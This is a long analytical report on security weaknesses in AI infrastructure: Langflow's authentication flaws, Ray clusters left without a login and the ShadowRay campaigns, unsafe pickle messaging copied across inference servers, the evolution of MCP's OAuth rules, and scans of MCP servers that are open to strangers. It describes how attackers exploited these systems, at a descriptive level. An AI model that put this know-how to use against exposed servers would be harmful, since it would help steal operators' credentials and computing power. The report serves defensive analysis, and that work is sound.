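IBM published its most serious recent bulletin on 28 October 2026. It lists four new flaws in Langflow, two of which attackers can exploit without an account and have a severity of 9.8 out of 10. IBM attributes one of the four to an incomplete earlier fix to an auto-login security control, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026).

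According to IBM's earlier *Security Bulletin* on Langflow's access controls, the part of the program that serves MCP requests checked a list of settings under which callers had to present a key, but the list omitted the default setting, "none". Under certain conditions, callers without a key therefore got through, and Langflow treated them as the superuser. IBM calls this an incomplete fix of a previous repair. The omission would have mattered far less if Langflow had treated unknown callers as guests with no powers.

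A program like Langflow can also receive requests by several routes, such as its web page and its MCP connection, and each route needs its own correct check. One of the October flaws involved the list of tools that Langflow offers to AI applications through MCP. A public toolkit for security testing already includes a module that uses the login bypass to read this list, though it doesn't run any of the tools. The module's author tested it on a server with automatic login turned on. The bulletin doesn't specify whether turning off automatic login is enough to protect a server, and IBM offers no workaround, so owners have to update.

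By the end of October, the known-exploited list already included six older Langflow flaws, among them the one from July. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported attempts to exploit a critical flaw ten days before the bulletin came out. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, knew of no attacks using the newly announced flaws as of 3 November. He advised anyone whose server had been open to the internet to replace the keys stored on it, since Langflow servers typically store credentials for AI services and databases.

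Version 1.13.0, released on 22 October, fixed all four flaws and turned automatic login off by default. Version 1.12.8, released the same day, did neither, so an owner could have installed a new version and still been vulnerable.

### Whether a warning counts as a safeguard

There is a reasonable case for relying on warnings. Developers can't foresee every setting in which people will use their software, and a warning in the instructions doesn't burden the many users who are already safe. Programmers can also understand such warnings better than most people. Lumelsky objects that relying on warnings makes users responsible for security and assumes that they read the documentation.

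Careless readers are only part of the problem. Langflow's warning was in the description of a setting, where people who never changed the settings had little reason to look. The default also contradicted the warning, because a feature meant only for development was on everywhere. The Inspector's warning was accurate about networks but didn't mention browsers. Metro's start-up message was wrong, although it was in the right place, on the screen of the person running the server.

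A session token keeps strangers out even if nobody reads the documentation. A warning in the documentation can help somebody decide whether to install a tool or where to run it, but it isn't a safeguard because it doesn't block anyone. Warnings probably work better when they appear just as a person is about to remove a protection, as with the Inspector's "dangerously" setting or the error message in Redis's protected mode. Both depend on a safe default, because otherwise there is no protection to remove and no moment to show the warning.

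Replacing a warning with a real safeguard gets harder the longer developers wait. Langflow's users had built their workflows without needing a password, and they had to prepare their accounts for one before upgrading to version 1.13.0. Those who didn't could be locked out. Langflow's documentation warns them not to delete and reinstall the program to get back in, because they could permanently lose their work.

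## AI computing frameworks that leave security to the network

Training or running a large AI model often takes more computing power than one machine has, so companies use software that spreads the work over many. Ray is one of the most popular programs for this. It began at the University of California, Berkeley, and its main developer, Anyscale, also sells a hosted version. The PyTorch Foundation, which now hosts the open-source project, counts more than 237 million downloads. Anyscale says organisations including Uber, Amazon and OpenAI use Ray in their live systems.

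Ray runs on a group of machines called a cluster. A user sends the cluster a job, which is a piece of code, and Ray divides the work among the machines. Ray is designed to run whatever code callers send, and until November 2025 it had no login of its own.

### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

In late 2023 the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four but declined to fix the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, which was Ray's lack of a login. Anyone who could reach a Ray cluster could run jobs on it.

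Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) gives two reasons for this decision, one of which is that the network outside the cluster is meant to protect Ray. Its example is a flaw, since fixed, that let a caller run code by sending a malformed web request. Any such caller could also have asked Ray directly to run the same code, so the flaw gave them no new power. This reasoning is sound if everyone who can reach a cluster is entitled to run code on it, but that is the internal-only assumption, so the argument can't be used to defend it.

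Anyscale's other reason is that users might trust a login too much and end up with a "facade of security". It offered no evidence for this prediction. An owner with a password might plausibly be less careful about the firewall, but the owners who had exposed clusters without a login were already careless about the firewall or didn't know they needed one.

Anyscale conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login in a future release, although it still thought that organisations shouldn't rely on one. It made this promise almost four months before the first report of attacks, but SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* says the company reconsidered only after researchers discovered them.

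The public catalogue of vulnerabilities marks CVE-2023-48022 as disputed. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) includes Anyscale's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray is not intended for use outside a strictly controlled network. The CVE programme takes no side in such disputes, as Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* explains.

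Oligo objects to the disputed mark because it can keep companies from learning about the flaw. Companies commonly find flaws with scanners, which compare the software they use with lists of known problems, and many scanners ignore disputed entries. In March 2024, Google's OSV database didn't contain this entry. The industry experts Oligo spoke to hadn't heard of it or of the Ray function that accepts jobs. Oligo sells software that monitors programs as they run, so it has an interest in showing what scanners miss, but OSV did lack the entry at the time. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* now lists the problem and marks it as disputed.

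A scanner that reported the entry would still have had limited use. Scanners usually check which version of a program is installed, and every version of Ray then lacked a login. The scanner would have raised the same alert for a cluster behind a good firewall as for one on the open internet, and the owner would have had no fixed version to install. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, a later Oligo report, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) acknowledge that companies can now detect the entry but still can't fix the problem by upgrading.

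The National Vulnerability Database also files the entry under server-side request forgery, which is probably the wrong category. Such an attack tricks a server into contacting other systems. Bishop Fox (2023) had reported a flaw of that kind in Ray alongside the missing login, and at first swapped the two identifiers. The company corrected its post on 4 December 2023, but the mistake seems to have remained in the database.

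### Two campaigns against exposed clusters

In March 2024 Oligo reported that attackers were taking over exposed Ray clusters, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. AI clusters suit this purpose because they contain expensive graphics processors. Oligo also found many credentials stored on the clusters, including database passwords, private keys, and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack, Stripe (a payment company) and Hugging Face (a site for sharing AI models). Some of the Hugging Face tokens would have let an attacker replace a company's published models with altered ones.

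The size of this campaign is uncertain. Oligo reported both thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters. It told TechTarget that it had observed around 500 exposed addresses, which could belong to hundreds of organisations (*Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*). These figures could all be right, because one address may lead to a cluster of many machines.

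Oligo's claim that the attacks had lasted at least seven months has weaker support. The first mining program it noticed dated from 21 February 2024. The claim relies on an earlier date, 5 September 2023, when a related address began accepting connections. Oligo infers from this only that the breach might have started by then.

Anyscale replied that none of its customers had reported related malicious activity. Its hosted service has its own authentication, so this is weak evidence about people who run the free software themselves. Anyscale also released a tool that lets owners check whether they have accidentally exposed a cluster. TechTarget called it an authentication tool, but Anyscale describes it as a way to verify settings.

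In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz reported another campaign, which may have begun in September 2024. The attackers used the functions Ray provides to distribute work to run their programs on every machine in a cluster. They used captured clusters to attack others. Several groups competed for the same machines and shut down each other's mining programs. According to SecurityWeek, one compromised server held 240 gigabytes of source code, AI models and data.

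The most widely quoted number from this report is 230,000, Oligo's count of Ray servers exposed to the internet. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed that some of them were vulnerable or already compromised, but didn't say how many, and they noted that some were decoys. News reports have blurred the distinction between exposed and compromised servers. SecurityWeek correctly describes the 230,000 as accessible from the web, but reports that attackers compromised many servers belonging to startups and research organisations. Oligo had written that many of the *exposed* servers belonged to such owners. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* presents the number as part of the attackers' campaign, although it came from Oligo's scans.

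It is also hard to say how much exposure grew. The increase would be 460-fold from the 500 addresses of March 2024. Lumelsky and Elbaz compare the new count with "the few thousand" they saw at that time, but a caption in their report calls the increase tenfold, which implies a starting point above 20,000. Decoys, or a change in how the Shodan search engine identifies Ray, could account for some of the difference between the counts. The counts are therefore poor evidence of how many more companies had exposed real clusters.

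*New Intelligence Links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, August 2026) attributes the second campaign to a group called TeamPCP, because the same servers and accounts appeared in its other operations. Lumelsky and Elbaz trace connected activity back to 2020 but can't be certain that the same people were behind all of it. The group also attacked internet-accessible Redis and Docker installations. It probably treated Ray as another product that often accepted requests without checking who sent them. *Cyber Brief 26-09* (2026), from the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, lists the arrest of two alleged members in Australia among the events of August 2026.

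### A login that users had to switch on

Anyscale delivered the promised login almost two years after announcing it, in Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, described a secret token that every machine and user in a cluster must present. Saglam wrote that the login would at first be "opt-out", which normally means on by default, but it was actually off by default.

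On the day of the release, the security company VulnCheck added CVE-2025-34351 to the catalogue. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* treats the default itself as a flaw and rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. By 2 December, VulnCheck had withdrawn the entry at the request of MITRE, the organisation that operates the catalogue. According to the National Vulnerability Database, the entry was rejected because it didn't describe a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and because it conflicted with CVE-2023-48022.

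The conflict with the older entry is a good reason, since both describe a Ray cluster that runs jobs for anyone. The other reason is more troubling because, if the vendor's security model determines what counts as a vulnerability, a vendor can exclude a missing login by saying its product belongs on a private network. IBM, by contrast, published a security bulletin with a CVE number for a similar default, Langflow's automatic login. Whether an open default gets a lasting entry therefore depends partly on who made the product.

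The National Vulnerability Database leaves rejected entries out of its search results by default, whereas a disputed entry stays in the catalogue with the vendor's objection attached.

### A way in that didn't need an open network

Another flaw in Ray, CVE-2025-62593, showed that keeping a cluster off the internet wasn't always enough. As with MCP Inspector, the attack went through the user's browser. If a developer running Ray on a laptop opened a malicious web page, an attacker could take control of the machine. Ray's developers had tried to reject requests from browsers, but a page opened in Firefox or Safari could disguise its requests.

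OSV's *Ray is vulnerable to Critical RCE via Safari & Firefox Browsers* attributes the flaw to the "longstanding decision" not to add any authentication to Ray. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* rates the flaw "Important" instead of "Critical" because the developer has to visit a malicious page. Ray 2.52.0 fixed it with a stricter check on where requests come from.

CISA added this flaw to its known-exploited list on 17 August 2026. According to The Next Web, federal agencies had until 20 August to act, and CISA didn't know of any ransomware attacks that used the flaw. CISA had given agencies three weeks to act on the Metro flaw. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, confirmed that the listing was accurate. CISA doesn't publish details of attacks, so the entry shows that attacks took place but not how many people they affected.

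Saglam also explained that a token stops the attack even if the check on browsers is flawed, because a malicious page can't read or guess the token. He called network isolation and authentication "complementary controls, not alternatives to each other". Anyscale had conceded in 2023 that a login might add another layer of defence, but it now recommended one to everybody, including developers working alone on a laptop.

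The browser check had other gaps. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27482* (2026) describes how the check didn't cover delete requests, so a web page could remove jobs or shut down running services. Requiring a token would have stopped those requests too, but token login was still off by default in February 2026.

Ray's developers are changing that default in two steps. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 automatically creates and uses a token when a script starts a new cluster on its own machine. When someone starts a cluster with a separate command, Ray uses the login only if a token already exists. Otherwise, it starts without the login and logs a warning. Version 2.61 requires a token for every cluster unless the owner turns the login off.

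Whether the login is on depends on the Ray version and how the owner starts the cluster. The change is recent, since Saglam still called the login opt-in on 19 August 2026. The detailed instructions for Ray 2.61 are in the documentation for the development version, so many users may not have that release yet.

The token's limits partly support Anyscale's earlier concern about false confidence. Everyone in a cluster shares one token, so it can't be used to tell which person sent a job. It never expires. It crosses the network in plain text unless the owner adds encryption, and Ray's developers warn against putting a cluster directly on the internet without encryption.

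### How copied code carried the assumption

The internal-only assumption can also be hidden in how a program's parts exchange messages. An inference server, which runs a trained AI model and answers requests, often consists of several processes that may be on different machines. Its developers have reason to trust the messages between these processes because their own code sends them, but that trust is misplaced if anyone else can send messages over the same channel.

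In 2024, Oligo Security found that Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models, accepted messages through the ZeroMQ messaging library without checking who had sent them. Llama Stack unpacked the messages with pickle, a format built into Python. Unpacking a pickled message can run code hidden inside it, so anyone who could send Llama Stack a message this way could take over the server. Meta fixed the flaw that October by switching to a format that carries only data.

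Oligo then found nearly the same code in vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source inference servers, and in products from NVIDIA, Microsoft and the AI company Modular. It named the pattern ShadowMQ. Some of the code had been copied line for line. SGLang's vulnerable file began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular's developers had borrowed code from both projects.

Oligo found the flaw first in Meta's Llama Stack, but the copying it documents runs from vLLM to SGLang and from those two to Modular. It gives no comparable evidence that vLLM or NVIDIA copied from Llama Stack, so these links don't show that Meta's code was the origin. Some of the developers may have made the same mistake independently, because the Python version of ZeroMQ offers a ready-made function that receives a message and unpacks it with pickle. Oligo notes that documentation rarely warns about functions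 like this, and that AI coding tools tend to repeat common examples whether or not they are safe, though it doesn't measure how often the tools do so.

Each project had to make its own fix, and the fixes differed. The table shows where each project stood in November 2025, according to Oligo and The Hacker News.

| Software | Response |
|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with a data-only format in October 2024 |
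| vLLM | Made a newer engine the default in May 2025; the old engine kept the flaw |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that messages come from a sender with the right key |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with another format |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research project | No fix |

Oligo counts the vLLM flaw as fixed, while The Hacker News points out that changing the default engine only avoids the flaw without removing it. Anyone who had deliberately chosen the old engine would still have been vulnerable.

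vLLM and NVIDIA fixed the flaw seven months after Meta did. During that time, a company could have installed every available update and still been running another framework with the same flaw. Oligo also describes the remaining cases as known problems without CVE entries, so a scanner that relies on the CVE catalogue would have missed them even without a dispute like the one over Ray.

Oligo reports finding thousands of ZeroMQ channels open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to live inference servers. Many other kinds of software also use ZeroMQ, and a channel has this flaw only if the program behind it unpacks messages unsafely, so the total isn't a count of vulnerable servers.

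### The operator or the maker

There is a serious case for blaming the operators who put Ray clusters on the internet. They had instructions in Ray's documentation to keep strangers out. They chose the network and could test it from outside, while Anyscale couldn't see how any of them had set it up. A login also creates real difficulties in a system of many machines. Oligo, which was critical of the outcome, reported that Anyscale considered adding one complex and likely to break existing set-ups. Version 2.59 supports this view, since once a cluster's main machine uses a token, other machines can't join until someone has switched on the login for each of them.

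The case against Anyscale is that it could have foreseen what would happen. The ransom attacks on open databases had begun years before 2023, and MongoDB had already changed its default in response. Oligo adds that the official guide for running Ray on Kubernetes encouraged users to let the control panel accept connections on all interfaces, as did many public cloud templates. The setting has legitimate uses, as it does in the MongoDB images on Docker Hub, but an operator who followed such a guide could have exposed a cluster without ignoring any instruction they had seen.

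The harm also became easier to foresee over time. In November 2023, Anyscale could reasonably regard the missing login as a design choice with a known risk. After March 2024, it had reports of stolen credentials and hijacked machines, but it took another 20 months to release even an optional login. In the meantime, its checking tool helped only owners who heard about it and ran it. The delay is harder to defend than the original design because a single change by Anyscale could have protected people who would never read a security notice.

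CVE-2025-62593 further weakens the case for blaming operators, because its victims could have been running Ray only on their own laptops, as the documentation advised. ShadowMQ also blurs the line between users and makers, since a developer who adapts a file from another project is both. The file's original developers can't warn people they don't know about, and users of the new product can't tell which assumptions came with the code.

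Companies that supply Ray as part of a larger platform can take on some of the responsibility for securing it. Red Hat builds what it calls a controlled network environment into OpenShift AI 3.0, its platform for AI work, which enforces Ray's recommended isolation by default. This works even if the operator hasn't read the warning and Anyscale knows nothing about the operator's network. It protects only Red Hat's customers, and someone who sets up Ray from a public template still depends on the settings the template's author chose.

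## How the Model Context Protocol moved from one machine to the network

MCP's developers dealt with logins sooner than Ray's did. The first version of the standard, from November 2024, had no login rules. The developers added rules four months later and have revised them in every version since, but the standard still lets a developer put an MCP server on the internet without a login.

### How an agent finds and calls a tool

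An AI application such as a chat program or code editor contains a Model Context Protocol (MCP) client, which exchanges messages with servers on the AI model's behalf. The protocol defines two standard ways to connect. The client either starts a server as a program on the same machine or sends web requests to a remote server's address. The messages mean the same thing either way, so a developer can move a tool from a laptop to the network without changing what it does.

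Until July 2026, each connection began with a handshake, in which the client and server agreed on a protocol version and exchanged lists of supported features. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), that month's version removed the handshake, and the client now includes this information in every request.

The client then requests a list of the server's tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a definition of the inputs it needs. For the analyst's order tool, the description might be "searches the order database" and the input might be the text of a query. The AI model uses this information to determine whether a tool would help with the user's request. If so, the client sends the tool's name and the inputs to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. The model may then call another tool, or correct its inputs and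 try again if the server reports a mistake, such as a date in the wrong format.

Because of this process, nobody has to program an agent in advance for each tool it may use. The same process lets a stranger's agent learn what an unfamiliar server does and start using it within seconds, unless the server checks who is calling. A server needs a login to show each caller only the tools that person may use; otherwise it has to offer everyone the same list.

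Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled" and recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. It also recommends that the application show its user what it is about to send. These precautions protect the user from a mistaken or manipulated agent, but they do little for the server's owner, because a stranger can use a client program that never asks for approval.

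### Local and remote servers

A local server usually runs with its user's permissions and takes requests only from the application that started it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says that a local server that communicates through standard input and output "SHOULD NOT" follow the protocol's login rules and should instead get its credentials "from the environment", meaning the settings a computer passes to a program when it starts. These credentials don't identify the caller, since there is only one.

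A remote server may receive requests from people its owner has never met. Such a server needs the same protections as any other web application, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, a study led from Fudan University in China. The server's owner has to identify callers, keep each caller's data separate and encrypt the traffic.

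Some servers run on the user's machine but accept web requests, so they need some of the same protections as remote servers. A draft of the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 rules recommends that they listen only on localhost and requires servers to check which website a request comes from, to block the attack route that researchers found in MCP Inspector.

MCP's main use seems to be shifting to remote servers. Zhou and colleagues cite guidance from Anthropic that agents can often handle local work without MCP, for example with command-line programs, while MCP connects them to live systems elsewhere. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits, four times the number at the start of the year, but doesn't separate local from remote use.

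Anthropic is also testing tunnels, which connect Claude to a server inside a private network without opening that server to the internet. A tunnel could have let the second company in the order-tool example use its copy of the tool without giving it a public address. But other programs on the private network could still use the tool unless it required a login.

### What each version required

The specification uses capitalized words to show how binding each rule is. "MUST" marks a requirement, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that developers may depart from for a good reason, and "MAY" or "OPTIONAL" marks a free choice. Third-party summaries often blur these differences.

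In the protocol's first version, authentication and authorization were "not currently part of the core MCP specification", according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024), though clients and servers could agree on their own methods. The project advised developers to build consent and access controls into their applications, but acknowledged that the protocol couldn't enforce this. That was a reasonable starting point for a standard that people used mainly on their own machines.

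In March 2025 the developers added rules based on OAuth 2.1. OAuth is a standard by which a user lets one program act on their account in another without sharing a password. With a remote MCP server, it works as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token, and the server refuses it and indicates where the user can log in.
2. The client opens that login page in the user's browser, and the user logs in and approves the client.
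3. The login service sends a short-lived code to the client through the browser.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token and includes the token in every later request.

The March specification from the Model Context Protocol project (2025) reads "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations". Servers that communicated over the web "SHOULD" follow the new authorization rules, and those that followed them "MUST" use OAuth 2.1. Zhou and colleagues call OAuth 2.1 "mandatory" from this version on. That is accurate for developers who adopted the rules, but a reader could easily conclude that every remote server needed a login, which the specification has never required.

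In the March version's main example, the MCP server logged users in and issued tokens itself. In June 2025 the developers moved this work to an authorization server, which may be a separate service. Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist who contributed to the rules, said that MCP servers were no longer responsible for either task. A company could therefore connect its existing login service instead of relying on each tool's author to write a secure one.

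The June version also tied each token to a particular server. Suppose a company's order tool and its meeting-room tool both accept tokens from the same login service. If neither checks which server a token is for, a dishonest operator of the meeting-room tool could use colleagues' tokens to query the order database. The Model Context Protocol project therefore ruled that servers "MUST validate that access tokens were issued specifically for them" and barred them from passing a client's token on to another service.

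The November 2025 version introduced a new way for client programs to identify themselves. Parecki (2025) wrote in *Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec* that the contributors wanted rules that would work for both large companies and hobbyists. Developers took time to adopt each version. In January 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) still described the June version as more widely implemented.

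The July 2026 version of the protocol, which the project called the largest revision since launch (Model Context Protocol, 2026), kept authorization "OPTIONAL" but tightened several login rules. For example, if a reply names the login service that sent it, the client must check that this is the service it contacted.

The table compares the five versions. Automatic registration lets an unknown client sign itself up with a login service. A metadata document is a file that a developer publishes to describe their client.

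| Version | Status of authorization | Main rule for those who adopted it | How an unknown client identifies itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Not part of the specification | None | No rule |
| March 2025 | OPTIONAL | They MUST use OAuth 2.1 | Automatic registration (SHOULD) |
| June 2025 | OPTIONAL | Servers MUST accept only tokens meant for them | Automatic registration (SHOULD) |
| November 2025 | OPTIONAL | Unchanged | Metadata document (SHOULD) or automatic registration (MAY) |
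| July 2026 | OPTIONAL | Clients MUST also check which login service replied, if the reply names it | As in November 2025, but automatic registration is due for removal |

The authorization page says "OPTIONAL", but other rules suggest that the maintainers don't consider open servers safe in general. Elsewhere in the July 2026 specification, they require servers that offer tools to "implement proper access controls", and the draft network rules recommend "proper authentication for all connections". A server that gives out public weather data could arguably meet these rules without a login. The order tool couldn't, but its developer could read only the authorization page and conclude that a login was optional.

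The July version also removed sessions, which servers had used to recognise successive requests from the same client. A server that needs to remember something, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now gives the client a reference to send back with later requests. If the server has a login, it can check that the basket belongs to the caller. Otherwise anyone who obtains the reference can use the basket, so the maintainers recommend references that are hard to guess and soon expire. Akamai, an internet security company, says the revision ended session hijacking but leaves developers to build important protections themselves.

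### Why adding a login was hard

Before an app can use OAuth with a service, its developer usually has to register it with that service, which issues an identifier for the app and often a secret. The developer of a photo-printing app, for instance, registers it with each photo service it will use. With MCP, however, users commonly choose the server themselves by entering its address. In *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, Carleton and Parecki (2025) say that the client's developer has typically never heard of the server, and the server's operator has never heard of the client. The server may not have existed when the developer released the client.

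Many clients also can't store a secret safely. A website can keep one on its own machines, but anyone with a copy of a desktop application can look for a secret inside it. MCP therefore requires clients to create a new secret for each login, using a method called PKCE. The client first sends the login service a value calculated from the secret, and reveals the secret only when it exchanges the code for a token. Someone who intercepts the code can't use it without the secret. PKCE proves that the program collecting the token is the one that started the login, but not which program it is.

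Automatic registration lets a client register with a login service without prior arrangement. The client sends its name and the address where it wants to receive the code, and the service gives it an identifier. But the service has no independent way to check this information. The Model Context Protocol maintainers warn that a malicious program could call itself Claude Desktop on the approval page and trick users into giving it access to their accounts.

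It also creates a lot of work for login service operators. Someone who uses the same application on a Windows computer and a Mac creates two registrations, so an administrator may see hundreds of registrations for one product. Strangers can also register applications without logging in, so operators have to guard against floods of registrations.

With the method introduced in November 2025, a client's identifier is the web address of its metadata document. The login service fetches this document to get the client's name and the addresses to which the service may send codes. A stranger can't easily publish a document on another company's website, so the address is better evidence of who made the client than a name the client supplies. An operator can accept only clients whose documents are hosted on certain websites.

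The metadata document doesn't prevent impersonation of desktop applications, which often receive their authorization codes on localhost. Another program on the same machine can pose as the genuine application, and the user will still see the right name on the approval page. Carleton and Parecki concede that their method is no safer than automatic registration here. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends that login services show users an extra warning. Proof from the operating system that a program is genuine would be a stronger protection than a warning, but the maintainers describe this as future work.

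Adoption may also be slow. Parecki and Smith's *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (2026), the OAuth standard behind metadata documents, was still a draft when they revised it on 6 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) keeps automatic registration available for login services that don't support the new method. Under the maintainers' policy, a feature due for removal stays in the standard for at least twelve months, so developers can rely on automatic registration until at least July 2027.

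Many MCP servers also use their users' accounts with other companies, which adds a second login. The user first lets the client use the MCP server, then lets the server use an account with another service, such as the note-taking service Notion. Notion deals only with the MCP server and can't tell which client is behind a request, so a malicious client might benefit from permission the user meant for another client. The specification requires these servers to ask the user to approve each automatically registered client before sending the user on to the other service.

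Adding a login also doesn't change what the server itself can do. If the analyst added OAuth to the order tool, the tool could identify which colleague was calling, but it would still reach the database through the shared account that can change every table. The analyst would therefore have to add rules about what each colleague may do.

### The test of 119 servers

Zhou and colleagues examined how well developers had implemented OAuth. They found 7,973 working remote MCP servers. About 40% of these offered their tools without authentication, and 2,428 used OAuth. They considered only the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised automatic registration, to avoid registering a test client with each operator by hand.

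They then excluded 387 duplicates, 32 servers that turned out not to need a login, and 7 whose login didn't involve the user. Another 573 couldn't be tested, which left 119. Of the 573, 316 had strict company access controls, 207 failed to connect or run properly, and 50 didn't support automatic registration after all.

The researchers connected to each server with an ordinary MCP client and recorded the messages exchanged during login. Their software flagged 379 possible flaws, and they confirmed 325 by hand. They used their own accounts and stopped before an attack would have reached anyone else's data. Every server had at least one flaw, and 39 had flaws in three or more of the study's four categories.

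| Category | What goes wrong | Servers affected, out of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic registration | The login service accepts unknown clients with too few checks | 115 (96.6%) |
| Clients on users' machines | The login service doesn't enforce the protections that replace a stored secret, or tells users too little before they approve | 102 (85.7%) |
| Common OAuth mistakes | Developers make errors that also occur outside MCP | 34 (28.6%) |
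| Access to other companies' services | The two linked logins don't protect the user consistently | 18 (15.1%) |

The last figure understates the problem, because only 81 of the servers connected to other services in this way, and 22% of those had such a flaw. The total of 325 is also slightly uncertain, since the study's counts for nine types of flaw add up to 335.

The results from the 119 tested servers apply best to public servers where any stranger's client can sign up. The sample is about 5% of the OAuth servers the researchers found, and every server in it accepted automatic registration because the test required it. The 96.6% figure therefore can't show how common registration flaws are among OAuth servers in general. The 316 servers behind company access controls, more than twice the number tested, were probably better protected than average. The researchers also found their servers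 through internet search engines, which don't cover private networks.

Some of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account, while others matter mainly when combined with other flaws. An attacker would often have to persuade a user to open a malicious link and approve a request. The researchers had obtained nine CVE entries when they submitted the paper, seven of them for registration flaws. They don't report that anyone had exploited the flaws.

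Such flaws are also common outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study, OAuch, which found that 97 of 100 OAuth login services left at least one known threat unaddressed. A test that checks for many possible mistakes will find at least one almost everywhere, so the share of servers with serious flaws would be more informative than the share with any flaw.

The researchers blame the flaws partly on how quickly the standard changed. They suggest many developers built only enough of the login for clients to connect and left out some of the checks. This is plausible, but the study doesn't compare servers built to different versions, so it can't show whether developers who followed newer rules made fewer mistakes. Some of the rules the researchers ask for already exist. For example, they want the specification to recommend metadata documents over automatic registration, which it has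 done since November 2025.

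## How many agent tool servers are open, and how to read the counts

The flaws that Zhou and colleagues found in OAuth logins affect only servers that have a login, and many MCP servers on the internet have none. Since July 2025, researchers have reported anywhere from 492 to more than 21,000 open MCP servers, and the share without a login has ranged from under a quarter to all of them. Most of this variation comes from how the researchers searched and what they counted. The best estimate so far is that about 40% have no login, and many of those are tests or demonstrations.

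### The scans

Two security companies published early counts in July 2025. *MCP Security*, from Trend Micro's TrendAI brand, reported 492 servers with neither a login nor encryption. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reported that Knostic had found 1,862 servers using the Shodan search engine. Knostic's researchers checked 119 by hand, and all 119 gave their tool lists to an unidentified caller.

Oliveira and Fiser's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* followed up TrendAI's scan some months later and counted 1,467 exposed servers. Cruz's *Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To?*, written for Bitsight, another security company, reported roughly 1,000 in December 2025.

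The scans grew in 2026. Censys added MCP to its regular internet scans in April. Zhou and colleagues looked for servers both with and without logins, so they could calculate the share without logins. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) counted servers and also tested them for security flaws.

| Date | Source | How the researchers searched | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | TrendAI | Internet probe | Not given | 492 with no login or encryption |
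| July 2025 | Goldberg (Knostic) | Shodan, then a request for the tool list | 119 checked, from 1,862 found | All 119 listed their tools |
| Some months later | Oliveira and Fiser | Follow-up to TrendAI's probe | Not given | 1,467 exposed |
| December 2025 | Cruz (Bitsight) | Tests of web addresses that showed signs of MCP | Not given | About 1,000 without authorization |
| 28 April 2026 | Censys | Its own internet scan, then four days old | Only services that answered strangers | 12,520 services |
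| 6 May 2026 | Censys | The same scan, then 12 days old | Only services that answered strangers | More than 21,000 |
| May 2026 (published) | Zhou and colleagues | Shodan and FOFA, a similar search engine, then a test message | 7,973 live servers | 3,233 (40.55%) without authentication |
| 21 July 2026 | Padilla | Eleven sources, including directories and code sites, then a test message | 464 servers that answered | 106 (22.8%) with no login |
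| July 2026 | Padilla | Security tests on servers from four scans | 414 servers | 380 (91.8%) without OAuth |

### Why 100% and 91.8% mislead

Goldberg wrote that all the servers Knostic discovered were insecure. That result was to be expected, because Knostic's tools looked for servers that answered a greeting from an unidentified caller, and a secure server would rarely do so. The 119 checks confirm that the method finds open servers, but they can't show how common open servers are.

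*Exposed by Design* has a similar problem. Its sample of 414 servers probably leaves out most servers with a working OAuth login, because Padilla confirmed a server only if it completed the MCP handshake without a token, and servers that follow MCP's login rules normally refuse such requests. Padilla acknowledges that the excluded servers may be different and that the effect on the results is unknown.

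Also, a server without OAuth may still require a login. Of the 7,973 servers in the study by Zhou and colleagues, 2,312 (29%) used a fixed token or key, a secret that the operator typically gives to users in advance. Counting every server without OAuth would have raised the study's figure from 40.55% to almost 70%. Padilla found that 106 of 464 servers let strangers use tools without any credential, yet the paper's discussion describes 91.8% as the rate of "unauthenticated servers".

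Padilla argues that many of the fixed tokens on the servers with reported flaws were empty or easy to guess. Such a token protects a server little more than having no login. The point is fair for those servers, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 414 it applies to.

Padilla's 22.8% is lower than the 40.55%, even though Padilla's sample leaned towards open servers, probably because the two studies defined "open" differently. A server can show its tool list to anyone but still require a credential to use a tool. *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, by the cloud security company Wiz, found that about 70% of the exposed servers gave their full tool list to an anonymous caller, but only about 42% returned real data when the researchers called a tool.

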